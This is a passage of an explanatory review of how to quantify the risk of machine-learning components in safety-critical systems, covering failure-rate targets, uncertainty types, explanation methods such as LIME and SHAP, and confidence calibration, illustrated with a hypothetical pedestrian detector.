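# Quantifying the risk of AI in safety-critical systems: uncertainty, formal bounds and traceability

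## What it means to quantify the risk of an AI component

Quantifying the risk of an AI component means estimating how often a trained model within a larger machine will contribute to harm, and how severe that harm will be. The component may detect pedestrians so that a car can brake, guide an aircraft along a taxiway or read a scan for a clinician. Engineers' long-established methods for judging the risk of valves, brakes and conventional software are poorly suited to trained models. Researchers, manufacturers and regulators have therefore proposed several other kinds of evidence: explanations of a model's outputs, estimates of how uncertain each output is, mathematical proofs, records of development, and measured failure rates. They disagree over which should decide whether a component enters service.

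### Hazard, risk and assurance level

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure can cause death or serious injury, severe damage to equipment, or environmental harm. A hazard is a state of such a system that can lead to harm. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes two hazards of SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The car may fail to brake for a person in its path (a missed pedestrian) or brake hard when no pedestrian is there (ghost braking). The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

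*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and other firms, adopts the definition of risk used in aviation standards, which combines the severity of an outcome with its probability. The worse the outcome, the less often it is allowed to happen. Severity also sets a component's assurance level, which is how rigorous the evidence for the component must be. In aviation the levels run from E, for a function whose loss has no effect on safety, up to A, for one whose loss would be catastrophic. The level governs how strictly people must specify, build and check the component, and is not a failure rate. The principle is that stricter rules leave fewer faults.

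All of this holds only under stated conditions. A component's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. SMIRK's is deliberately tiny: a single-lane rural road, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain of the AI component within it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats both as central to its framework. EASA's definition covers the distribution of conditions as well as their range. For a camera, it matters how often it rains, not just whether the domain includes rain.

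### A pedestrian detector and its target

The running example is a hypothetical car whose camera-based pedestrian detector triggers automatic braking. The numbers are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose that the braking system may fail to brake for a pedestrian at most $10^{-7}$ times per hour of driving, or once in ten million hours. (Aviation's limit for losing a function such as flight control, $10^{-9}$ per hour, is a hundred times stricter.) Suppose also that a pedestrian conflict, a moment when the car will hit someone unless it brakes, arises once per 100 hours, which is $10^{-2}$ per hour. The largest tolerable chance of a miss in any one conflict is then

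$$p_{\text{miss}} \le \frac{10^{-7}\ \text{failures per hour}}{10^{-2}\ \text{conflicts per hour}} = 10^{-5}\ \text{failures per conflict.}$$

The detector may miss one conflict in 100,000.

This division assumes that the detector gets the whole allowance, with nothing left for worn brakes or a broken cable. If the detector got half, its limit would drop to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The division also assumes that every miss causes a failure to brake, with no second sensor to catch it. The limit also depends on where people drive. A car that meets a conflict every 10 hours in a crowded city needs a detector with a tenth of the miss rate, $10^{-6}$ per conflict, to reach the same hourly figure.

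Real requirements for such detectors often use a different unit. Borg and colleagues let SMIRK's recognition component miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. This is far above the target of $10^{-5}$, but it is a rate over single images, and the component must process at least ten images a second. If misses in successive images were independent, the chance of five in a row would be $0.07^5$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, which is below the target. But the misses are probably far from independent, since a pedestrian who goes undetected in one image looks almost the same a tenth of a second later. Another SMIRK requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian goes undetected in more than one image. Even this does not give a rate per conflict, because the system may still brake for a pedestrian it missed in two of the five images.

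The detector is also only part of what decides whether the car stops. In EASA's terms, an AI component comprises at least one item containing a trained model, plus the conventional processing before and after it, and it sits inside a subsystem of a larger system. In SMIRK, a radar first picks out an object and computes the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the camera image goes to the pedestrian detector. A second model then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The brakes engage only after these checks. Each check makes ghost braking rarer but adds another way to miss a real person, so the system's failure rate differs from the detector's miss rate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the general point that proving a component meets its specification does not establish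 what happens when components interact.

### Why learned behaviour breaks the usual method

Engineers normally assure software by writing a requirement for the system, breaking it into finer requirements, writing code for each, and testing the code against them. Two widely used standards, ISO 26262 for the electronics of road vehicles and DO-178C for airborne software, assume a process like this. According to Tambon and colleagues, people construct conventional software deductively, by writing down its rules, whereas machine learning produces the rules inductively from training data.

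One of SMIRK's requirements is that its detector identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance. No programmer wrote code that describes what a person looks like, so a reviewer cannot trace the requirement to the lines that implement it. How the model responds to a pedestrian in an unusual coat depends on the images in its training set and how training used them. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of such a model may be hard to describe through a flow-down of requirements and cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) quote a slogan for this, "data is the new specification", in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

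A second difficulty matters more for quantifying risk. Delseny and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 covers both random and systematic errors in hardware, but only systematic errors in software. A software bug gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, and engineers who find it can remove it. Software safety therefore relies on assurance levels, on the reasoning that with enough care, the remaining bugs should be few enough to accept. But a trained model has errors that no amount of care removes, because learning from a finite sample is a statistical procedure. A team could follow every step of its process correctly and still produce a detector that misses some pedestrians. Bensalem and colleagues write that assessors of conventional safety software can at least entertain the idea that it is perfect, while failures of a learned model are too easy to find for that.

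The detector can miss a person even when every chip and line of code works as designed. A newer automotive standard, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), addresses such hazards.

How much this changes depends on how the model's own error compares with the risk that the system can tolerate. Delseny and colleagues offer a useful rule for three cases. If the model's error is far above the tolerable risk, stricter engineering of the model will not make the system safe enough, and it needs some independent protection. If the two are of similar size, model errors and engineering faults both matter, and their combined risk must stay within the limit. If the model's error is far below the tolerable risk, ordinary engineering faults dominate and the existing standards are sufficient. A detector that only just met SMIRK's 7% limit would need independent protection to reach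 the hypothetical target, unless its misses were close to independent from image to image.

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns against exaggerating how new machine learning is, arguing that the belief that it is a wholly new kind of software engineering has led to widespread abandonment of traditional requirements engineering. SMIRK supports the warning, since its developers wrote requirements for the data (for instance, every image must show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint) and a matrix linking them to the safety requirements they serve. EASA's proposal, learning assurance, takes a similar approach. It consists of planned actions that give confidence that a team has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven development process. EASA (2026) has since put a third issue of the concept paper out for comment, so the wording may change. Requirements on data are still weaker than requirements on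 code, because a complete and well-balanced set of images makes good behaviour more likely but does not determine what the model will do with the next image.

### Rain and wheelchairs

Bensalem and colleagues give a formula for the quantity that the detector's target limits. For a network $N$,

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x).$$

Here $x$ is a possible input, $f(x)$ the correct answer and $N(x)$ the network's answer. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. $O_p(x)$, which engineers call the operational profile, is the probability that $x$ occurs in operation. The sum is the share of wrong answers, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Bensalem and colleagues equate it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. If $x$ ranges over whole conflicts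 rather than single images, the detector's target is $G \le 10^{-5}$.

Two kinds of uncertainty contribute to this number. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. In a heavy downpour, a camera's image of a road with a pedestrian can be practically identical to its image of the same road without one, and then no amount of training would let a model tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. For example, a detector may miss a person in a kind of wheelchair that never appeared in its training data, even when the image is bright and sharp. Training the model on more pictures of such wheelchairs would probably fix this.

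The formula splits the error into the same two parts. The aleatoric part is the error that remains even for the best conceivable classifier. The epistemic part is the gap between that classifier and the best network of the chosen design, plus the gap between that network and the one that training produced. Bensalem and colleagues add that training cannot reduce the aleatoric part, but better data collection can. For example, a thermal camera might well distinguish the two images that rain makes identical.

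The boundary therefore depends on what the designers can change, and authors draw it in different places. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) counts natural processes as a source of epistemic uncertainty, while Bensalem and colleagues classify possible shifts in the data after deployment as aleatoric, which might then include the strange wheelchair. The distinction is useful mainly for choosing a remedy, such as another sensor or a slower car for rain and more data for the wheelchair. The risk from the wheelchair is also harder to measure, because a test set collected in the same way as the training set will probably lack it too, making the estimate of $G$ too low.

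### What a regulator can ask

Suppose the detector fails on the unfamiliar wheelchair and the car does not brake. An assessor before approval, or an investigator afterwards, can ask several questions about that failure. Each question requires different evidence, and each community tends to prioritise a different kind. Tambon and colleagues found that researchers mostly study these subjects separately.

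The usual evidence for why an AI component gave a particular output is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards, such as a heat map of the image regions that most affected the result. The strongest advocates of such explanations work in explainable AI and in medicine. Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, calls explainability a "prerequisite for deployment", arguing that a radiologist cannot act on a prediction they cannot interrogate. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposal for Britain's National Health Service, would include explanations in hazard logs and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). It treats explanations as core safety evidence, but as "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside tests of performance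 and safety.

*How sure should we be of this output?* The evidence here is a well-calibrated confidence score, which means, for example, that about 90% of detections with a stated confidence of 90% should be right. If the detector's confidence had dropped when the wheelchair appeared, the car could have slowed. Calibration is the first concern of many machine-learning researchers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats the ability to quantify and manage uncertainty as central to trustworthy performance. Kshirsagar, who regards a confident error as more dangerous than an abstention, calls reliable uncertainty estimates a second prerequisite.

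Specialists in formal verification ask what a component can never do, and answer with a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Aviation authorities already regard such methods as viable for conventional software. Delseny and colleagues describe proofs about a small network that advises drones on avoiding collisions. One proof shows that the network raises no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. Such proofs are harder for the pedestrian detector, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a person in a wheelchair.

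*Where did it come from, and can a failure be traced?* Aviation regulators and safety engineers rely on traceability, meaning recorded links from requirements and data, through training and testing, to the deployed model and its logged behaviour. EASA wants systems to record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigation. With such records, an investigator could establish whether any data requirement mentioned wheelchairs and which version of the model was in the car. The NHS proposal instead uses "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct how a model reached an output, which is a question of explainability.

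*How often will it cause harm?* This question sums up the others, and reliability engineers and statisticians put it first. They count failures over a known number of hours or conflicts. Delseny and colleagues describe an annex to SOTIF that uses the rate of rear-end collisions without automatic braking to calculate how many kilometres of driving a developer must record to show that the new system's hazards are rarer. *CUBICS* (2026) presents a method that estimates a component's failure probability separately for each situation, such as a type of weather or lighting, and weights the results by how common each situation is.

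That weighting is the sum for $G$ with similar inputs grouped together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the detector misses one conflict in a million in ordinary weather and one in a thousand in heavy rain, and that 1% of conflicts happen in heavy rain. Its overall miss rate is $0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. This is above the target of $10^{-5}$, even though the detector's miss rate is a tenth of the target in ordinary weather, where 99% of conflicts happen.

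## The case for explanations and what explanations leave unanswered

Miss rates can show that a detector misses far more conflicts in heavy rain than in ordinary weather, but not why. The detector may depend on shadows that vanish under thick cloud, or on a contrast between clothing and tarmac that is lost when both are wet. Post-hoc explanations, the subject of explainable AI (XAI), are one way for designers to find the cause.

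### Cues that a test set can miss

Explanations are most useful when a model gives right answers for a bad reason, because they can expose a fault that an accuracy figure hides. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced the explanation method LIME in 2016. Their small classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, a map of the image regions behind that output highlighted the snow rather than the animal. If every wolf in a test set stood in snow and no dog did, such a classifier would pass with an excellent score.

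CoDANN II came out of a project that EASA ran in 2020 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. It describes how one of Daedalean's aircraft-spotting networks mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The network's training images showed R66 helicopters, whose rotor rests on a part with a triangular shape much like a cone's. This resemblance is a plausible but unproven cause of the error. An engineer could test it by painting out that part in the training images and retraining the network.

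Cima and colleagues also discuss the machine-learning folklore about a tank detector that responded only to the time of day. They point out that an ordinary data requirement would have prevented this, by spreading images with and without tanks evenly over the hours when the system had to work. Explanations are then a backup for conditions that nobody thought to include in the requirements. Cima and colleagues compare using explanations to classical testing. The engineer starts by suspecting that the model uses its data in a way that does not fit real operating conditions, and gathers evidence until there is enough to reject that suspicion.

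### Explanations for developers and for operators

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need "development and post-ops" explainability, an account detailed enough to reveal leftover bias or unintended behaviour in a model. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need operational explainability. EASA considers an operational explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate.

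How much explanation an operator needs depends on who makes the decision. A display that highlights nearby traffic only has to meet the existing rules for cockpit displays. An assistant that proposes a diversion route must also provide explanations, because the pilot has to accept or reject the proposal. If an explanation shows that the route is based on an outdated weather report, the pilot has a specific reason to reject it. A fully autonomous flight has no end user to receive an explanation. The draft third issue of the EASA paper extends the guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

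EASA notes that in a time-critical situation, the end user may gain nothing from a real-time explanation. Emergency braking is one example, because no driver could study a heat map in the few seconds before a collision. Explanations of a pedestrian detector can therefore help only the people who work on it before or after the drive.

With the recorded camera images and the exact version of the model, an investigator could compute explanations for the frames in which the unfamiliar wheelchair appeared and check whether any part of it raised the detector's score. Cima and colleagues argue that this work helps people understand a failure more deeply than noting that it fell within the permitted probability. A miss caused by an unfamiliar wheelchair and one caused by low sun count equally in a failure rate, but they need different repairs.

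EASA does not accept explanations as a substitute for other evidence. It makes learning assurance a prerequisite because it considers explainability "impractical" without confidence in a model's performance. It still asks for explanations because it acknowledges that learning assurance may leave the inner design of a complex model too opaque.

### How the main methods work

A saliency map is a heat map of influential image regions. The simplest way to make one is occlusion. Cima and colleagues slide a plain rectangle across a photograph of a helicopter and record how far the network's probability for "helicopter" falls at each position. The map is brightest where the probability falls most.

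A faster method uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Near the image $x_0$, it approximates the score $g$ by a linear function:

$$g(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The size of each entry in $w$ gives the influence of one pixel. Computing $w$ takes a single backward pass through the network, but the approximation is reliable only for small changes, not for one as large as removing a whole pedestrian from the picture.

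LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also replaces the model with a simpler one near a single input, but it needs no access to the model's internals. The software divides the image into patches, greys out random selections of them, runs the model on each altered image and fits a linear model to the results. The general aim is to find the simple model $g$ that minimises

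$$E(g) = L(\hat{f}, g, \pi_{x_0}) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the original model and $L$ measures how badly $g$ approximates it. The weighting $\pi_{x_0}$ makes altered images count more the closer they are to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by counting the patches $g$ uses. The output is a short list of patches, each with a number for its influence. Someone has to choose the patches, the weighting and the length of the list.

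SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, was the work of Lundberg and Lee in 2017. It borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The players are the features of the input and the payoff is the model's score. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the score when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

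The bracket is the rise in score from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front averages this rise over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose that the pedestrian detector examines a person on a zebra crossing, and treat the image as having just two features, the person and the crossing. With both visible the detector's score is 0.90. It is 0.60 with only the person, 0.30 with only the crossing and 0.10 with neither. (These numbers are invented.) Two features can arrive in two orders, so

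$$\phi_{\text{person}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.60-0.10)+(0.90-0.30)\bigr] = 0.55,$$

$$\phi_{\text{crossing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.30-0.10)+(0.90-0.60)\bigr] = 0.25.$$

The shares add up to 0.80, the difference between the full score and the score with neither feature. An engineer who saw that the crossing contributed 0.25 would have good reason to collect more pictures of people away from crossings. The calculation needs four runs of the model for two features and over a million for twenty, so practical versions rely on approximations.

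A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. The usual example is a loan application that would have succeeded if the applicant's income had been higher. If the car brakes only when the detector's score reaches 0.70, a counterfactual for the zebra-crossing image is that without the crossing, the score would have been 0.60 and the car would not have braked. A safety engineer would find this more alarming than a share of 0.25, although both come from the same four scores.

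### Testing the explanations themselves

An explanation can look sensible and still have little to do with the model. Cima and colleagues summarise Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 tests for saliency maps. One test compares the map for a trained network with the map for an untrained network. If the two look alike, the map cannot depend on anything the network has learned. Another compares the map for the trained network with the map for a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without any learning.

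The plain gradient method and Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, passed these checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive contributions to produce cleaner pictures, failed them. This failure is worrying because an engineer checking a pedestrian detector hopes to see a crisp outline of the person, and an edge detector would draw one for any photograph. Cima and colleagues warn that such pictures can create false confidence because people tend to favour what confirms their beliefs. Even passing the checks shows only that a map depends on the trained network, not that it describes the network correctly.

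Methods that depend on the model can still give different results. For the four invented scores above, if LIME gives all four versions of the image equal weight, its linear fit assigns 0.55 to the person and 0.25 to the crossing, the same as the Shapley shares. If it leaves out the version with both features hidden, which is the least like the original, the values become 0.60 and 0.30. Both calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and nothing in the detector determines which is the right one to measure. With thousands of pixels instead of two features, the differences can be far larger.

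Two detectors can also have the same explanation but behave differently. Suppose a second detector has the same scores for the full image and the empty one, but scores 0.75 for the person alone and 0.45 for the crossing alone. Its Shapley shares are again 0.55 and 0.25. With the threshold at 0.70, the second detector finds the person when the crossing is absent, and the first does not. An assessor who saw only the shares could not tell which car would stop. The four underlying scores would show this, but they are simply test results on altered images.

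Slack and colleagues also showed in 2020 that a developer can deliberately make a model's explanations hide the real basis for its outputs, even when the explanations come from established methods such as LIME and SHAP. An assessor therefore cannot simply trust an explanation from a party with an interest in the verdict.

### What practitioners report

Two interview studies give an idea of how industry uses explanations. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew both explanation methods and certification. The experts had successfully used explanations to find errors in existing systems, to check during development whether a model was plausible and to understand their data better. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they knew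 its criticisms and doubted its reliability.

Some of them expected explanations to matter little in certification, either because thresholds on measured performance are already enough or because the methods cannot be robust and complete enough for complex applications. Others, especially those who had found real faults using explanations, argued that anything that helps to prevent dangerous defects belongs in certification. Even they regarded explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

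Two of the experts pointed out that certification bodies check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to a standard, but assume that the evidence itself is correct. This is a problem because an explanation can be wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the explanation is right, which Fresz and colleagues think hardly possible at present, or the certifier must examine how the software produced it, which requires knowledge that few certifiers have.

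*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross et al., 2023) reports a similar result from 36 interviews at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Interviewees valued explanations for finding errors and supporting safety audits, but held that explanations alone cannot establish a safety claim. Some wanted certifiers to test models as black boxes, on datasets that only the certifiers hold. Others expected certifiers to require developers to understand their models in depth. Decker and colleagues also found that safety engineers, who would have to build the safety argument, mostly did not know the explanation methods.

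The interviews by Fresz and colleagues are less encouraging about whether explanations help the people who receive them at work. Interviewees described projects that failed because the intended audience could not understand the explanations or had no time for them. Several experts noted that physicians want explanations only in particular cases, while researchers tend to assume that users always want a full one. Many doubted that explanations build justified trust, because a user who cannot judge the model usually cannot judge the explanation method either.

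These are the opinions of small groups, and Fresz and colleagues recruited theirs from their own professional networks. Even so, the two groups of interviewees work in different industries and agree on the main point, which fits the NHS proposal's description of explanations as corroborative evidence better than Kshirsagar's claim that they are a prerequisite for deployment. A direct test would compare people's decisions with and without explanations, including cases where the model is wrong. A useful explanation would help a clinician distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. One that made the clinician readier to accept every output would improve decisions when the model was right but worsen them when it was wrong.

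### Transparent models and proven explanations

Because of the weaknesses of post-hoc methods, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones. One of her examples is a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one for the label "husky" and one for "flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they cannot explain why either label would be right.

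Her group's alternatives include a classifier with few enough if-then rules that a person can work through them by hand for any input. Another is a neural network that compares each input with learned typical examples, which people can inspect. Cima and colleagues point out that this second design still contains a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow in full. They set transparent designs aside for aircraft detection because they assume a simpler model could not reach the required performance.

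That assumption is reasonable for camera images, which consist of hundreds of thousands of pixel values with no individual meaning. It is much weaker for a decision based on ten measured quantities, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and Rudin's advice is hard to fault in such cases. Her advice can also apply to part of a system. For example, SMIRK's rules against physically implausible detections are a small transparent component that checks an opaque one.

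Another response is to keep the opaque model but prove that its explanation is correct. Formal methods can, in principle, identify a set of pixels that is sufficient for an output, meaning that no permitted change to the other pixels would alter it. Such a proof could establish that the pixels showing the person on the zebra crossing are enough for a detection, whatever the rest of the road looks like. It would not depend on the random samples that make LIME unstable, and an assessor could check it without trusting the developer. However, Fresz and colleagues note that formal methods in general often require too much computation for neural networks of realistic size. The proof would also cover only that one arrangement of pixels, which changes when the person takes another step.

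### Certification by understanding

In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) make the most ambitious recent case for explanations. They want certifiers to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", and compare an explanation to a structural inspection, which shows why a structure holds and not just that it has held so far. They worry about rare, severe events, which a model's test results may not include. Inspecting what the model relies on could reveal a weakness before it causes an accident.

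Under the framework, engineers would compare a model's explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws. They would also test the model under unfamiliar and extreme conditions to see whether its explanations remain stable, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

The first part suits fluid mechanics, the field of Vinuesa and colleagues, where a model that violates the conservation of mass is certainly wrong. No comparable law determines what a pedestrian looks like. The other two parts could work for a pedestrian detector, but only once someone had shown that the detector misses pedestrians more often when its explanations are unstable. An engineer would have to count misses to show that, so this use of explanations depends on measured performance. Vinuesa and colleagues' framework uses performance and explanations together. They also warn that explanations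 can be illusory and need rigorous validation of their own. Their article proposes the framework but does not report using it to certify a working system.

### Why a correct explanation gives no failure rate

Even if engineers could obtain a perfectly accurate explanation of any output of the pedestrian detector, they would still not know whether it misses fewer than one conflict in 100,000. The miss rate $G$ covers every situation on the road, whereas an explanation describes how the detector reached its output in one situation. The explanation does not include the correct answer or how often that situation occurs.

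The zebra crossing makes this concrete. Suppose that accurate explanations reveal that the detector leans on crossings, and that further tests put its miss rate at one in a million at crossings and one in ten thousand elsewhere. If 20% of conflicts happen away from crossings, the overall rate is

$$0.80 \times 10^{-6} + 0.20 \times 10^{-4} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-5},$$

about twice the limit of $10^{-5}$. If only 2% do, the overall rate is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and the detector meets its target. The detector and its explanations are the same in both cases. The explanations made a real contribution, because without them nobody might have thought to separate crossings from other roads. But the two miss rates came from tests, and the share of conflicts away from crossings has to come from observing traffic.

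Examining more explanations does not remove the problem. If the detector relies on a misleading cue in one conflict in a thousand and misses every one of those conflicts, its miss rate is a hundred times the limit. An engineer who inspected accurate explanations for 1,000 randomly chosen conflicts would still have a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of finding nothing wrong. Explanations for a sample of conflicts are subject to the same statistics as any other test on a sample, and they take longer to read than a pass or fail result.

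Misses are also harder to explain than false alarms. When the car brakes for nobody, an engineer can examine the false detection, but a missed person may leave no detection to examine. The engineer must then learn from another source that a person was there before asking why the score was low. If heavy rain hid the person completely, a correct explanation would add only that no part of the image raised the score.

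Cima and colleagues use the word "explanation" for something that yields failure probabilities. They argue that the training data, the record of the development process and a statistical argument about performance on new data together explain a system as a whole, and do so better than anyone can explain complex human decisions. The probabilities come from the statistical argument and do not depend on explanation methods such as saliency maps.

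## The case for calibrated uncertainty on each prediction

A confidence score comes with every output, so a car can act on it before a collision, whereas an explanation of a missed pedestrian usually comes afterwards. Advocates of uncertainty estimates argue that a component can be safe without always being right, provided its scores reliably drop when it is likely to be wrong. When the score drops, the car could slow down, or a hospital's software could pass a scan to a doctor. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake when its network cannot confidently tell whether the road ahead is clear.

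A network's confidence scores have to be accurate as probabilities if other software is going to use them. A tracking filter, for instance, combines readings from several sensors and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. If a camera network's confidence is exaggerated, the filter will give it more weight than a radar that is right. Cima and colleagues therefore ask engineers to analyse calibration with particular care when a network's output goes into such a filter.

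### What calibration measures

Let $\hat{Y}$ be a network's answer, $\hat{P}$ its confidence in that answer and $Y$ the truth. The network is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A finite test contains few outputs with exactly the same confidence, so engineers sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

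$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs, $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those outputs that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

Suppose that the pedestrian detector produces 1,000 detections in a test. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 540 of these (90%) are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.70, and 300 of these (75%) are right. Then

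$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.75 - 0.70| = 0.05.$$

The detector is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. These errors nearly cancel, so its average confidence (0.85) is close to its overall accuracy (0.84). An engineer who compared only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the detector is almost perfectly calibrated.

Errors can cancel within a bin in the same way. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so their top bin runs from about 0.933 to 1. Confidences of 0.94 and 0.99999 both fall in that bin, although the difference between them is critical for a detector that is allowed to miss no more than one conflict in 100,000. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest using the largest gap in any bin (the maximum calibration error) instead of the average, but wide bins can hide errors in that measure too.

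Good calibration is also not enough to make a score useful. If the detector gave every detection a confidence of 0.84, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone tell the 160 wrong detections from the 840 right ones. A missed pedestrian may also leave no detection, so an engineer who wants to learn about misses has to examine the probability of a pedestrian in every part of the road, including those where the detector reported nothing.

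### Correcting confidence with one number

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way classification tasks. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true by 2017. They tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%. Deeper and wider networks tended to have worse calibration. The training curves suggest that calibration worsens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by pushing its confidence closer to 1. Late in one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

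Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same temperature $T$:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. To choose $T$, an engineer finds the value that makes the correct labels most probable on images not used in training, which takes a fraction of a second. For the 110-layer network, this correction cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, with over 10,000 parameters fitted to 5,000 images, raised the ECE to 25.49%.

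In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report that temperature scaling is still the most popular method of its kind. They add that later work has qualified the claim that bigger networks are worse calibrated, and that more flexible corrections can compete with temperature scaling when engineers constrain them properly. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the raw scores that never changes which class scores highest.

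Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration images, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every answer into a certainty. They point out that the calibration set is then probably too small, and that the method adds overconfidence. This is a risk for safety-critical systems because a more accurate detector is more likely to make no mistakes during calibration. A detector that is wrong once in 100,000 cases would usually get through a few thousand images without an error. One of Mattei and Loureiro's fixes is to forbid temperatures below 1.

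A single temperature also cannot correct the scores of the 1,000 detections above. With two classes, lowering 0.95 to the correct 0.90 takes a temperature of about 1.34, which also lowers 0.70 to about 0.65 when it should rise to 0.75. The method doesn't help with the unfamiliar wheelchair either. In a two-class detector it changes the scores but not their order, so if the wheelchair scored lower than an empty road before the correction, it will still score lower afterwards.

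### Asking several networks

One way to detect a lack of knowledge is to compare several networks that fit the training data about equally well. Their outputs should be similar on familiar images and may differ on unfamiliar ones. Cima and colleagues liken this to repeating a measurement. Running a single network again would be pointless because it always gives the same output for the same image.

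A deep ensemble is the simplest version. Engineers train, say, five networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Training the ensemble and running it on the road each take five times as much computation as a single network. SMIRK must process at least ten images a second, so it would need at least fifty network runs a second.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, a common technique called dropout. In use, it runs the network several times on each image, with different units switched off each time. Training takes no more computation than usual, but the repeated runs add computation for every image.

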